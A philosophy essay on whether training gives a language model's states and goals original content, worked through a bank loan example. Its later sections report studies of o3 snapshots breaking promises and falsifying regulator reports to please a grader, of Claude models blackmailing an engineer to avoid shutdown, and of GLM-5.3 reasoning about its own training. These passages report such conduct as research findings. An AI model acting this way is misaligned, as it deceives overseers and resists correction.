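Outsiders other than legislators might also help to make a group an agent. Townsend (2013), in *Being and Becoming in the Theory of Group Agency*, raises a puzzle about how Pettit's group agents come into existence. Pettit thinks that people with a common purpose can turn themselves into a group agent by adopting procedures that keep the group's judgements rational. For example, if a committee's majority votes contradict one another, the members can vote on which judgement to revise. Townsend asks who turns the people into a group agent. If the group does it, the group must already be an agent. If the members do it together, they must intend to become something like cogs in another agent's reasoning, and he doubts that anyone can intend that as an action of their own.

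The doubt seems exaggerated. People who join a jury or committee knowingly agree to be bound by votes they may lose, and intending to do so is not mysterious.

Townsend's tentative solution draws on Robert Brandom's reading of Hegel. On this reading, being a rational agent involves having obligations and entitlements, which nobody can have without recognition from others. The recognition has to be mutual. In Brandom's example, I become a good chess player by earning the recognition of people whom I recognise as good players. Townsend suggests that members of a group could similarly petition a wider community to treat them as a single agent, and that the group would be one if the community did so.

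If Townsend is right, the bank depends on outsiders for more than its legal form. The bakery's owner demands reasons from it, and other banks hold it to its promises. This could be a reason to say that they confer its agency. But even in the chess example, the other players don't choose my moves. Recognition might make the bank able to owe an explanation without determining what its finding is about. It's also doubtful that recognition is always needed. Someone who regularly beat grandmasters in anonymous online games would be a good player before anyone knew who she was. Recognition more plausibly creates obligations than abilities, and having beliefs seems closer to an ability.

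Townsend's account is harder to apply to AI systems. His puzzle about groups doesn't arise for a language model, because the developers who train it are already agents and don't have to become the model themselves. Recognition is therefore less needed to explain how a model could become an agent. If it is necessary anyway, the model must recognise others as well as be recognised. The bank's members can recognise other people before the bank is an agent, and can petition on its behalf, but a model has no members to do this. It can produce a sentence accepting someone's authority, but this is recognition only if the model already has attitudes towards that person, and its critics deny that it has any.

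## Does training give an AI system's states a content that no designer chose?

A language model's internal states come from training, whatever recognition by others does for a bank. If the model that refused the bakery has a state about the bakery's finances, training has to explain how it got one. The people who wrote the training text are not parts of the model, but they and the developers may have fixed what its states are about, which would be dependence of origin. Whether they did depends on what they decide and what they leave to an automatic process.

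### Inside a training run

Suppose the training text contains the sentence "The bakery could not repay its loan." If the model, given everything up to "its", assigns "loan" a probability of 0.2, its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of 0.2, or about 1.6. A probability of 0.9 would have meant a loss of only 0.1, and a probability of 0.01 a loss of 4.6. The loss is high when the model gave little chance to the token that actually came next. For a passage of n tokens, the software adds up the losses:

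L = −[log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(xₙ | x₁, …, xₙ₋₁)]

Here x₁ is the first token, x₂ is the second, and p(x₂ | x₁) is the probability that the model gave the second token after seeing the first. The software then works out how L would change if each parameter were slightly larger. These rates of change make up the gradient, ∇L, and every parameter takes a small step in the direction that lowers the loss:

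new parameters = old parameters − η∇L

The number η sets the size of the step. After the step, "loan" is a little more probable in that context and the other tokens are a little less so. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023) mention models with more than a hundred billion parameters, which developers trained this way on hundreds of billions of words.

They also set out the steps of the reinforcement learning that follows. Developers pick prompts that might elicit bad answers, such as a request for bomb-making instructions or a factual question with only one right answer. The model answers each prompt several times, and people rank the answers by written norms such as honesty and harmlessness. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these rankings, and the software changes the first model's parameters so that its answers get higher scores from the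 reward model.

People choose the training text, the network's layout, the loss, the prompts and the norms, but not what any particular parameter or internal state will encode. Stone and Stojnić illustrate this with the word "racket". Early in training, the model's states for different occurrences of the word differ only randomly. The updates push the states for some occurrences one way, because this helps predict nearby words like "tennis" and "serve", and push others another way, because this helps predict "din" and "banging". The model ends up with different states for the sports equipment and the noise, although nobody specified that the word has two meanings.

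### The words in the letter

The refusal letter's meaning is separate from the content of the states that produced it. Long before there were language models, banks sent automatic letters using programs that took a customer's name and balance from a database and put them into a sentence somebody had written. Stone and Stojnić accept the usual explanation that such letters get their meaning from the design, because engineers built the program so that its sentences would report the data correctly. How "you" can refer to a customer the engineers never met is slightly puzzling, but a billboard that tells passing drivers "Jesus loves you" raises the same puzzle without any program.

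This explanation doesn't work for a chatbot, which usually has no stored fact to put into words and no rule that matches facts with sentences. Stone and Stojnić discuss a conversation in which ChatGPT invited the writer Amanda Guinzburg to send over "those pieces", apparently meaning her essays. No designer had decided that the program would need to refer to her essays, or that it would use these words to do so.

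Their own explanation, which appeals to social convention, also relies on the history of words. They argue that even in people, the word uttered depends on which item the speech-producing machinery selects, not on which word the speaker intended. Someone who means to say that cats belong to the family Felidae, but says "rats" by mistake, has said something false about rats and would be marked wrong in a quiz. A language model also selects among stored items, which it acquired from text where people used the words. Its output therefore consists of those words with their conventional meanings, just as a chess program makes real chess moves without intending to follow the rules.

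In *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless*, Anandi Hattiangadi and Anders Schoubye argue that nothing gives a language model's words one meaning rather than another, because meaning depends on the speaker's intentions and a model trained to predict tokens could at most have intentions about tokens. They imagine that Sita sees something stuck in a window, believes it is a flying mammal and says that a bat is stuck there. The object is obviously a piece of sports equipment, and everyone else takes her to be talking about that. They think that most people would still judge that she said something false, and that only her intention could explain why. They also think a speaker's intention determines which conventions apply, since a "boot" is footwear in Canada but can be part of a car in Britain.

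One reply is that a model can borrow the meanings of its words from the community that uses them. A student who knows the mathematician Peano only from an unreliable website can still say something false about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye, following Saul Kripke, answer that the student must at least intend to use the name as other people do. Someone who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark is not using it to refer to the emperor.

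Hattiangadi and Schoubye base part of their case on the claim that the model encodes "bat" in the same way whatever the word means. That is true of the number that stands for a token at the start, but the states that the model computes from it depend on the surrounding words, and Stone and Stojnić cite strong evidence that these states distinguish between senses. The quiz contestant is also a problem for Hattiangadi and Schoubye, because he never intended to use the word "rats". Their case is stronger for pronouns, since "she" in a story about two women could refer to either. Stone and Stojnić reply that rules of language often settle what a pronoun refers to, too. They cite the sentence "Margaret Thatcher admires Ronald Reagan, and George W. Bush absolutely worships her", which sounds like a mistake even though everyone can tell whom the speaker had in mind.

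In *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, Grindrod (2024) argues that a model's outputs can be meaningful even if the model fails every plausible condition for mental content, because words get their meaning from a language that already exists. Grindrod applies Ruth Millikan's theory that a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that explains why they kept being reproduced. The function of the word "loan" is to help people communicate about loans, because that is why they keep using it, and a model that reproduces the word can pass this function on. This is a good reason to think that the bakery's letter means something, but its meaning is then clearly derived, because it depends on other people's language.

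### How learning could give a state content

A theory of inner states can't explain their content by pointing to an existing language, because that would only describe more borrowed meaning. It has to start from relations that don't already involve meaning, such as causation. Smoke carries information about fire because fire causes it, but smoke is not a belief about fire, partly because it can't be mistaken. If a machine fills a stage with smoke without any fire, only a person who infers that there is a fire is mistaken.

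Fred Dretske argued that learning can turn an indicator into a representation. For example, a rat might be in a cage where pressing a bar produces food only when a light is on. Some state in the rat's visual system already indicates the light, but at first it has no effect on bar-pressing. As the rat learns, this state comes to cause the pressing because it indicates the light. Indicating the light is now the state's function, so the state is in error if something sets it off in the dark. *Notes on Cohen, Oates, Beal and Adams*, a set of course notes on machine learning of this kind, lists Dretske's conditions: the state must indicate something, have the function of indicating it, and have acquired that function through learning.

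Dretske's theory distinguishes the rat from a fuel gauge. According to a summary of his views in *The Nature of Consciousness*, the reading on a gauge depends on what it measures, but people give the gauge its function, whereas a natural system has functions of its own. A trained model is like a gauge in that people built it for their own purposes. But no engineer gave any of its states the function of responding to "racket" in the tennis sense. The state that does this came to affect the model's predictions because it carried useful information, much as the rat's state came to affect its behaviour.

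Millikan's theory applies to inner states as well as words. Theories like hers, which explain content by function, are called teleosemantic. Coelho Mollo and Millière give the example of cells in the visual cortex that respond to edges. Evolution preserved these cells because they detected edges, so a cell that fires when there is no edge misrepresents what is there.

Godfrey-Smith (1992), in *Indication and adaptation*, argues that Dretske's attempt to join correlation and function fails. The two don't always go together. Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that a prey animal may often react to a predator that isn't there, because a false alarm does little harm and missing a predator may be fatal. The animal's alarm state has the function of detecting predators, yet it is usually wrong. This suggests that function matters more than how reliably a state indicates something.

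### Can a system trained on text refer to the world?

A language model has learned only from text, which raises a problem that goes back to the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, who imagined trying to learn Chinese from only a dictionary written in Chinese. Every definition would lead only to more symbols. A language model works with vectors (lists of numbers) rather than symbols, but it seems to be in the same position. Coelho Mollo and Millière call this the vector grounding problem. They argue that the model's states have to connect with the things the words refer to, and that linking words to images, to one another or to a database isn't enough, because we can then ask what makes the images or database entries about anything.

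In a later post for the Brains Blog, Coelho Mollo and Millière give two conditions for this connection. The state must carry information about something in the world, perhaps through a long chain of causes. Evolution, learning or training must also have selected the state because it carried that information.

Coelho Mollo and Millière think language models can meet the condition about information because people who live in the world wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still think about it because we learned of it from others. A model adds another link to this chain of reports. The comparison is imperfect because a person who reads about uranium has already seen and handled other things, while a model depends completely on other people's reports. Coelho Mollo and Millière acknowledge that this difference is substantial.

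It is harder to establish that training selects a model's states for what they indicate about the world. Next-token prediction is a task about text, so a model that predicts "cheese" after "the moon is made of" succeeds if the text continues that way, even though the claim is false. One argument is that training with rewards changes this when raters rank answers for truthfulness. Success would then depend on how the world is, and training would preserve states because what they indicate about the world helps the model answer correctly.

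This argument assumes that raters reward truth. Stone and Stojnić report that raters, and reward models built on their preferences, often prefer an answer that convincingly supports a user's mistake to one that corrects it. Where approval and truth differ, training favours states that track approval, so the argument gives us reason to think those states are about what raters like.

Coelho Mollo and Millière suggest, more tentatively, that predicting text may be enough in a narrow domain such as a board game. A model trained only to predict legal moves will do better if it keeps track of where the pieces are. Researchers can test whether it does by finding the internal state that seems to encode the position, changing it to match a different position, and checking whether the predicted moves change accordingly. According to the 2026 post, research on such models indicates that they encode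 board positions in ways that affect their outputs. This is better evidence than a correlation, because a state could match the board without the model using it.

A similar caution applies to findings about colour. Patel and Pavlick showed GPT-3 a few colour words with the numbers that computers use for those colours, and it could then give roughly the right numbers for other colour words. The model's colour terms must therefore have a structure like that of the colours. But Coelho Mollo and Millière deny that resemblance alone gives a state content, because it is trivially easy to find some mapping between two sets of things.

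Cojocariu (2026), in *How Do We Ground 'Grounding'*, agrees that Coelho Mollo and Millière have identified the right kind of grounding but argues that the problem remains unsolved. Wolfgang Stegemann, commenting on their post, objects that a thermometer correlates with temperature without understanding it, and that more complicated causes wouldn't change this. His objection is weaker than it sounds, because Coelho Mollo and Millière say explicitly that a system can have states with content without understanding anything or having a mind. But someone who argues that the model has beliefs then needs more than their theory, since a state with content might not function as a belief.

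### Postcode or repayment?

Suppose the second lender also has a small trained network that reads application forms and predicts how likely each applicant is to repay. The developers trained it on 2,000 old loans, 1,000 to people in the north of a city and 1,000 to people in the south. Borrowers repaid 950 of the northern loans and 800 of the southern ones. After training, one internal state is active for every applicant with a northern postcode and no others, and it raises the predicted chance of repayment.

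The state carries information about both postcode and repayment. Whenever it is active, the applicant certainly has a northern postcode and, based on past cases, a 95 per cent chance of repaying. If a state represented whatever it correlated with best, this one would represent the postcode. But then almost nothing could represent repayment, because nobody can observe it in advance, and we couldn't say the state was wrong about a northern borrower who defaulted.

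David Papineau's chapter *Teleosemantics* describes a different test, on which a representation has the function of guiding behaviour to suit some condition, and that condition is its content. A vervet monkey's eagle alarm is about eagles because the monkeys' response to it is appropriate when an eagle is near. The network's state leads to loans, and a loan is appropriate if the borrower will repay. By this test the state represents repayment, and it misrepresents the northern borrower who defaults.

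Dretske's example of the rat supports the opposite conclusion. The rat's internal state came to cause bar-pressing because pressing the bar while the light was on produced food, yet we say the state represents the light, not the food. Similarly, the network's state may represent the postcode, and the higher forecast of repayment may be the network's learned response to it. The state would then be right about the borrower who defaults, since she does live in the north, and the mistake would be in what the network inferred from that.

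Frances Egan, in a comment on the blog post *Was Psychosemantics a Failure?*, says that no available theory based on information or function picks out content as determinate as we suppose our thoughts to have. The network fits her claim, because we could have a complete record of its training and still not know which content to assign. Coelho Mollo and Millière also raise the possibility that a model's states have content that matches no human concept. For example, a state in a larger network might respond to a mixture of postcode, income and length of employment that no language has a word for.

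More facts about how the network works could narrow the choice. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) recommends looking at what a representation does within the larger system. The developers could feed in forms with no postcode but with a high income and a perfect record of past payments. If the state stayed inactive, it would be hard to argue that it represented repayment. If it became active for many different signs that a borrower would repay, the postcode would seem to be only one piece of evidence for what it represented. Suppose the network also estimated how far away each applicant lived. If the developers switched the state on by hand and this estimate changed along with the forecast, that would favour the postcode.

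All of these tests can be run without asking the developers what they meant. Labeling the state "creditworthiness" would not change what triggers it or what it does. Suppose the developers had misread the old records and thought the repayment column showed who had opened a savings account. The numbers would have been the same, so the same updates would have produced the same state, and it would predict repayment just as well. The network therefore passes the test for origin, because its state would still be about repayment if its makers had had something else in mind and everything else were the same.

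If the developers had trained the network on a column about savings accounts, the result might have been different. Their choice of objective can affect what a state represents by changing which states are useful in training. They need not have had that content in mind.

The meaning of a letter to a southern applicant is the same whichever answer is right. If the letter says that she is unlikely to repay, the sentence is about repayment because of what the English words mean, even though the system's state that produced it might represent only where she lives.

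### People chose the objective and wrote the text

A critic can accept all this and still object that people run the whole process. Keshet argues that the training objective for a language model encodes statistical regularities in how people use words, not meaning or truth, so any content the model's states have must come from outside. The formula for the loss has no terms for bakeries or debts, but a selection criterion need not specify everything that turns out to be useful. Natural selection favours animals that leave more offspring, and cells that detect edges helped some animals do that.

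Wojciech Kryszak, another commenter on the Brains Blog post, continues the point about the objective by comparing trained models with the ordinary controllers that keep a machine at a steady speed or temperature. Engineers also tune these controllers so that their internal states guide successful behaviour, and in both cases, he says, people judge what counts as success. He asks why a trained model should be so different just because its makers understand less of what they are doing.

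A designer's ignorance of a system's states shouldn't by itself give those states original content. If a gardener sets a sprinkler's dial at random, nobody would say that the dial's position has original content. Original content depends instead on whether the system has acquired states that it uses because of what they indicate. The designer of a temperature controller normally decides in advance which signal stands for the temperature, whereas a model's developers let training determine which states stand for what.

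The content of a state isn't necessarily derived just because someone chose the standard of success. An experimenter decided that a rat would get food for pressing a bar when a light was on, but the rat's state is still about the light. Similarly, shepherds chose which dogs to breed, but a sheepdog that notices a straying ewe doesn't get the content of its perception from them. A critic can reply that rats want food and that dogs could see long before anyone bred them, while the model had no wants and no states about anything before training. This reply shows that training has to do more for the model than for the animals, but not that training is unable to give the model's states underived content.

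A different difficulty arises if content depends on history. Philosophers discuss an imaginary being called Swampman, who forms by chance with exactly the internal organisation of a living person. If content depends entirely on evolutionary history, Swampman's states are at first about nothing. *The Concept of Representation in ML* reports Nicholas Shea's view that they could acquire content once Swampman began to interact with the world and learn from feedback. Similarly, if a faulty computer filled a blank file with random numbers that happened to match the second lender's trained parameters exactly, the copy would also refuse the bakery, without having been trained.

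If the copy's states are about the bakery's finances, content doesn't depend on the people who ran the training, because they had nothing to do with the copy. If its states are about nothing until it learns for itself, training history is essential to the original model's content, and the critic can argue that people were essential to that history. The defender would have to reply that those people were essential as causes, and that a state can need causes without deriving its content from them.

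### Is human intentionality derived too?

Dennett gives a more radical reply to the charge that a model's content is borrowed. In 1987 he argued that human intentionality is derived too, because natural selection designed us. He thinks a memorised shopping list is no more intrinsically about milk than a list on paper. In a later paper he describes people as survival machines for their genes, and calls the genes "Unmeant Meaners". If he is right, the developers' part in producing the model doesn't distinguish it from us. In *Postscript, 1994* (Dennett 1994), he says he was dumbfounded that philosophers dismissed or ignored this suggestion, since the biology behind it was uncontroversial.

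Nanay (2006), in *Symmetry between the intentionality of minds and machines*, objects that the biology is more controversial than Dennett supposes. If our intentionality derives from natural selection, selection must at least partly explain why we have it. Elliott Sober argues that selection never explains why an organism has a trait, because it only eliminates organisms. Suppose an animal is born with a mutation that gives her sharp eyes. Her brother lacks it and dies young, while she survives and has a daughter who inherits the sharp eyes. The mutation and inheritance explain why the daughter has them, and she would have had them even if her uncle had lived. Karen Neander replies that selection can help to explain traits when its effects accumulate over generations. Nanay points out that Dennett's argument requires Neander to be right.

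A defender of the distinction has a simpler answer, which doesn't depend on which side is right. A state's content is derived if it comes from someone else's states or practices. Natural selection isn't an agent, so it has no plan and no thoughts about milk to pass on. Nanay notes that selection has no plan, but doesn't think this alone would stop Dennett from calling our intentionality derived. It would stop him if "derived" means borrowed from another mind. In that sense, evolution explains how people came to have original intentionality, and Dennett has given no reason to call it derived.

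Even if Sober's argument holds in biology, it doesn't carry over to training. Gradient updates repeatedly change the parameters of a single model, rather than deleting bad models and leaving good ones alone, so they explain why that model has the states it has. This helps those who say the states have functions, but it also poses a small problem for them. Nanay holds that intentionality is derived only if something external explains it, and the model clearly meets that condition. He adds that meeting it isn't sufficient.

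Dennett's comparison is more useful if we drop his claim that people's intentionality is derived. Suppose evolution gave our visual cells their content, and this content is original because nobody had it in mind. Then selection can produce original content. Training is a similar process, and although the model's developers had aims when they started it, they had no thoughts about most of the states it produced. The critic needs to explain why starting the process on purpose should make the content of those states derived.

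### What a bank writes down and what it learns

The bank's board, by contrast, wrote in its credit policy that the security must cover the debt, and the staff who read it already knew what the English words meant. An officer has to understand the policy before it can affect a loan, whereas the network's state affects loans without anyone understanding it or knowing it exists. If all English speakers forgot their language, the written policy would become mere marks, but the network's state would still respond to postcodes.

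But a bank can also learn things that nobody wrote down. Suppose a few officers happen to favour northern applicants and have fewer bad loans as a result. The bank promotes them, and new recruits copy how they work. Ten years later the whole bank is wary of southern applicants, although no policy mentions them and each officer believes he is judging character. The habit has spread because it helped the bank avoid bad debts. If a history like this gives content to the network's state, it should give content to the bank's habit too, and that content need not match anything the officers have in mind.

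The two processes still differ in what they started with. The bank's habit consists of officers' judgements, which were already about the applicants before the bank promoted anybody, whereas the network's parameters were about nothing when training began. So if learning can produce content at all, the network is the clearer case of content that didn't start out as someone else's.

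## Do an AI system's trained goals belong to the system or to its developers?

Even if training gives a model's states content that nobody chose, the model's goals might still belong to someone else. Suppose a lender trains an AI agent to keep the lender's bad debts down. A critic will say that the lender wants low bad debts and the agent merely carries out that wish. But we could say something similar about a loan officer who learned from her manager to worry about bad debts. Her worrying serves the bank, yet the aim is hers if it guides what she does. Whether we can hold her responsible for that aim is a separate question, although most of the arguments about design concern responsibility.

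### Engineered values

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä (2016) imagine a robot that is conscious, has emotions, and can examine its values and keep the ones it finds best supported. They argue that even this robot might not be responsible for what it does, because it matters how it came to have these abilities and values. Philosophers who deny that robots can be responsible usually name something robots lack, such as emotions, and roboticists usually answer that they can build it into the next generation. Hakli and Mäkelä avoid this exchange by assuming from the start that the robot has these capacities.

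Hakli and Mäkelä adapt the argument from one about groups, in which people create a group agent to serve a purpose of their own and this purpose becomes the core of the group's values. List counts it in the bank's favour that its decisions can differ from its members' opinions. Hakli and Mäkelä reply that the members designed the bank to work that way and have good reason to want it to. The members also control every action through which the group acts. Robots, however, at some stage begin to operate without continuous human control, so Hakli and Mäkelä need a reason why past control should matter. They find one in the work of the philosopher Alfred Mele.

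In Mele's example, Ann is a philosopher who happily works twelve hours a day. Her equally talented colleague Beth has thought carefully about how to live and prefers a broader life. Their dean hires psychologists to find out what drives Ann, and brainwashers to give Beth the same values. Beth now loves the long hours and, on reflection, approves of her values, as Ann does. Mele holds that Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, even though they are now psychologically alike in every relevant way.

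Mele's explanation relies on the idea of an attitude that someone can't shed. Beth can't shed her new love of work if her psychology prevents her from voluntarily doing anything that would get rid of it or greatly weaken it. If she also didn't arrange to be in this condition, the attitude is compelled, and she doesn't have it authentically. Unlike Beth, a new robot has no earlier values for brainwashers to remove. But Mele applies the same idea to a being that a devil creates with its attitudes already in place, and Hakli and Mäkelä think robots are in that being's position.

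Hakli and Mäkelä (2019), in *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents*, argue that no product of engineering can have the autonomy that responsibility requires. They don't think learning makes any difference, because a robot needs something to pursue before it can learn anything. An example is a reward function, the rule that scores a robot's behaviour in reinforcement learning. They treat the reward function as one of the robot's own attitudes, but one that programmers installed and the robot can't get rid of.

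Even if they are right, Beth still wants to do philosophy, so her case, like Courtenage's cases of manipulation, is about responsibility, not intentionality. Hakli and Mäkelä also say that a compelled attitude need not come from an agent. A goal that didn't come from an agent can't be borrowed from one, so a goal can be inauthentic in Mele's sense without being derived.

That remark also makes it harder to distinguish robots from people. Most parents could not stop caring whether their children live, and they did not make themselves this way. Hakli and Mäkelä answer that only certain kinds of outside influence undermine autonomy. But if the influence need not come from anyone, they need to explain why engineering is worse for autonomy than evolution or an ordinary upbringing.

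Gudmunsen (2023), in *Artificial Moral Agency*, partly agrees with them. He argues that designed systems generally can't be responsible because they aren't autonomous. Some types of design might avoid this problem, and he thinks the most promising method is to let artificial agents evolve. Gudmunsen has since argued that designed agents can be responsible under all the mainstream theories of responsibility. He examines philosophers' replies to cases like Mele's devil and finds that each allows a designed agent to be responsible but puts different limits on the designer. If responsibility depends only on an agent's present abilities, the designer would presumably have to build in the right ones. Under Mele's theory, the designer would presumably also have to leave the agent able to shed the values it started with.

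Gudmunsen treats groups and machines alike on intentionality. According to many theories of collective agency, a group has intentional states if it has functional states that others can suitably interpret as intentional. He argues that many artificial agents already meet this standard.

### What the model learned from its grader

Hakli and Mäkelä's point about learning depends on the reward function being one of the robot's own attitudes. For a language model like the second lender's, the reward function is part of the training software, and the lender runs the finished model without it. Training produces a model whose behaviour scored well, but several different goals could have led to the same scores. In one experiment, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin, and it learned to run to the right instead.

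Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, looked for a less obvious substitute. A model rewarded for good code might come to aim at what its developers want, or at whatever gets a high score from the grader, the automatic process that evaluates its work. A model with either aim behaves the same way as long as the grader gives high scores to what the developers want.

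To tell them apart, the researchers changed what a model believed about the grader. They trained it further on thousands of invented memos, articles and transcripts in which the grader prefers one style of Python code and somebody else, such as OpenAI's leadership, prefers the opposite. A second copy of the model got documents with the preferences swapped. If f is a feature of the code, such as double quotation marks, and R is the share of answers that have it, the basic measure is:

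gap = R(grader wants f, leadership doesn't) − R(leadership wants f, grader doesn't)

A model that always followed the grader would have a gap of 1, one that always followed the leadership would have a gap of −1, and one that ignored both would have a gap of about 0. The researchers gave the two parties opposing preferences because in earlier trials, when the documents described only one party's preference, models tended to infer that the others wanted the same thing.

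Researchers tested the method on three versions of an open model, one trained to please the grader, one to please users and one to please OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method identified the right party each time. It was less reliable on other tests, and on three of them the version trained to please users slightly favoured the grader.

They then applied it to four snapshots from a training run of OpenAI's o3 model that aimed to improve capabilities and included no safety training. Averaged over 14 coding tests, later snapshots sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader. The trend was clear on some tests and doubtful on others.

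Quotation marks are harmless, so the researchers also tried honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a certain file-editing tool, and then had to break the promise to complete its task. These are the rates at which it broke the promise:

| Snapshot of o3 | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
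|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

A second test, in which the model could falsify reports to regulators, showed the same pattern. The researchers picked out one run of the promise test as an illustration. In that run, the late model recalled that the leadership regarded any broken promise as a failure, then reasoned that its score would depend on passing the tests, and broke the promise.

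The method also suits the question of whether a model has goals, because we find out what people want in a similar way. If a man says he walks to the bakery for the exercise, we can tell him the bakery has closed and see whether he still goes. Højmark and colleagues changed a belief, and the late snapshot's behaviour changed as we would expect if it wanted to satisfy the grader. List's conditions require representations and goals to produce action together, and this result is better evidence that they do than a single refused loan is.

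A goal can be about someone's standards without being that person's goal. For example, a student who cares only about her history examiner's marking may learn just what the examiner rewards, even though the examiner wanted her to learn history. A critic might reply that a model that pleases the grader is indirectly obeying OpenAI, because OpenAI built the grader, but the model's goal can differ from OpenAI's in the same way.

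### Values in writing

Developers can also bring a model's goals closer to the ones they intend. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn et al., 2026) describes attempts to do this at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In fictional tests, Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. The researchers came to think that no reward had taught the models to do this. Safety training had consisted mostly of chats, and they thought that when a model had to act on its own in an unfamiliar situation, it fell back on what it had learned from human text, including science fiction about badly behaved AIs. In one test, a Claude model misbehaved more when the scenario gave the AI another name.

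The researchers first trained a model on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant resists a similar temptation. This reduced its rate of misbehaviour only from 22 to 15 per cent, averaged over three kinds of scenario. When the assistant in the examples also discussed its ethical reasons, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which a user faces the dilemma and the model gives advice, worked as well as the largest set of examples in which an AI faces it, and also led to better behaviour on a broader assessment.

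Anthropic describes the character it wants Claude to have in a 20,000-word constitution, which Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell (2026) discuss on the podcast *Scaling Laws*. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on documents about this constitution and on stories about AIs that behave well. Its rate of blackmail fell from 65 to 19 per cent, although the stories were not written to target blackmail. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) found that two models given the same final training in good behaviour can still end up with different values, depending on which written specification they were trained on beforehand. Examples of conduct evidently don't determine which goal a model learns from them.

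When this kind of training works, the critic has a better case than with the network that learned from old loan records. The people who wrote the constitution described the values they wanted, whereas the network's developers never needed to have repayment in mind. Even so, if the constitution's writers had privately meant something else by the same words, training on those words would have produced the same model. The critic could then say that the values come from the public meaning of the words. But people also learn values from books, and a reader who keeps acting on them after losing the book has made them her own. The critic can again reply that the model, unlike the reader, started with no goals.

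There is also some evidence that a model can learn about a character without fully adopting it. After training on the constitution, models gave different answers when researchers asked what Claude thinks than when they asked what the model itself thinks. Similarly, many employees could explain what their company's mission statement says and give a different answer about what they believe themselves.

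### Why a faulty tool has no goals of its own

The late o3 snapshot's readiness to break promises for the grader counts against dependence of origin. If its goals got their content from what the developers had in mind, it should have aimed at what they intended. But departing from a maker's intention doesn't show that a thing has goals of its own, because any faulty tool does the same. A bakery scale that reads 50 grams too heavy overcharges customers without wanting to.

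Persistently pursuing the wrong result doesn't make the goal the tool's own, either. Suppose the bakery's oven stays at 240 degrees when the dial is set to 200. If someone opens the door, the oven heats harder until it is back at 240. Nobody chose that temperature, but the baker would still be right to call the oven broken.

A goal is the system's own only if the system also represents ways of reaching it, chooses among them as its information changes, and does this in situations unlike those in which it learned. The system can then make mistakes by the standard of its own goal. In a possible example described by OpenAI, a model correctly recognises that it is in a safety test, where its developers want it to refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly concludes that the test rewards obedience. If it obeys in order to be rewarded, it fails to do what its developers want and also fails to get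 the reward. The oven can't make this kind of mistake, because nothing in it represents one way of reaching 240 degrees as better than another.

By this standard, there is some reason to say that the late o3 snapshot has a goal of its own. In quite different tasks, it changed its behaviour when given new, false information about the grader. The claim is limited, because Højmark and colleagues treat reward-seeking as something a model does in certain kinds of situation, not as a fixed trait. Searle would also say that these are only as-if goals, since nothing here shows that the model is conscious.

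An AI system's goals can also be its own when they match the ones its developers intended. Højmark and Newman (2026), in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior*, report that a language model called GLM-5.3 occasionally reasons, without prompting, about how its present actions might affect its later training. For example, it reasons that a bad action now could be reinforced and make similar actions more likely, or considers what kind of agent it wants to be. In their examples, the model seems to think that the goals it is protecting are the ones its developers intended. If it really has those goals, they are its own even though its developers share them, just as a nurse's concern for her patients is her own even though the hospital shares it.

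This behaviour is also relevant to Mele's condition, because a system that could influence its own training might have some control over which values it keeps. Hakli and Mäkelä assume that robots have no such control over the attitudes their programmers installed. But a model that reasons about its training can't necessarily direct it, and the model in these examples was preserving its values rather than shedding them. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model's written reasoning often doesn't correspond neatly to what it does. Højmark and Newman guess that the habit grew out of reward-seeking during training. If so, the developers didn't intend the process that led the model to protect their intentions.

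### Are an AI system's objectives pre-programmed?

In *Artificial Intelligence (AI) and the Relationship between Agency, Autonomy, and Moral Patiency*, Formosa, Hipólito and Montefiore (2025) deny that current AI systems are genuine agents. Their example of a basic agent is a bacterium, which constantly adjusts to its surroundings to survive. They argue that machine-learning systems operate within rigid, pre-programmed objectives, so their goals are more apparent than real.

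Programmers write the training objective, but we can't infer from it what the finished model pursues. No programmer gave o3 the objective of breaking promises when the grader rewards it, or told Claude to blackmail engineers. The premise that AI systems have "pre-programmed objectives" is true of the formula that scores the model in training, but these cases count against it as a claim about the goals the model acts on.

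Formosa and colleagues also compare current AI systems to people whose values come from an oppressive upbringing, which fits this evidence better. In their view, training, data and feedback impose values on the systems, which can't critically revise them. But people who grew up under oppression still have goals and act on them, even if they aren't fully autonomous. The comparison supports the view that AI systems lack autonomy but makes it harder to deny that they are agents.

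Their bacterium also differs from a language model in that it dies if it fails to find food. A bank that made enough bad loans would collapse, but the second lender's model would stay the same after a thousand of them unless somebody withdrew or retrained it. If a thing has goals only when its own survival is at stake, a bank is a better candidate for having goals than this model is. However, that requirement has nothing to do with who supplied the goals, since baker's yeast still has to feed to stay alive even though people bred it for their own purposes.

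### Corporate habits that nobody designed

Corporations can acquire habits that nobody designed, which weakens the contrast drawn so far between designed corporations and trained AI systems. Nobody designed the bank's wariness of southern applicants, and precedent can create a habit in the same unplanned way. Suppose a loan officer lets a farmer skip a payment after a bad harvest and means it as a single exception. The next year, another farmer asks for the same treatment, and a colleague follows the loan officer's example. Ten years later, the bank forgives a missed payment after every bad harvest, although no policy mentions this. Hess argues that a firm can give itself the principles it acts on, and this bank seems to have acquired one without anybody proposing it.

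A bank can also acquire a goal that its board would reject. Suppose the board wants more careful lending and pays officers a bonus when recorded bad debts are low. The officers discover that a late loan doesn't count as a bad debt if they postpone its due date, and soon they are all doing it. An AI agent rewarded on the same figure might learn the same trick, though unlike the officers it may have had no wants to start with.

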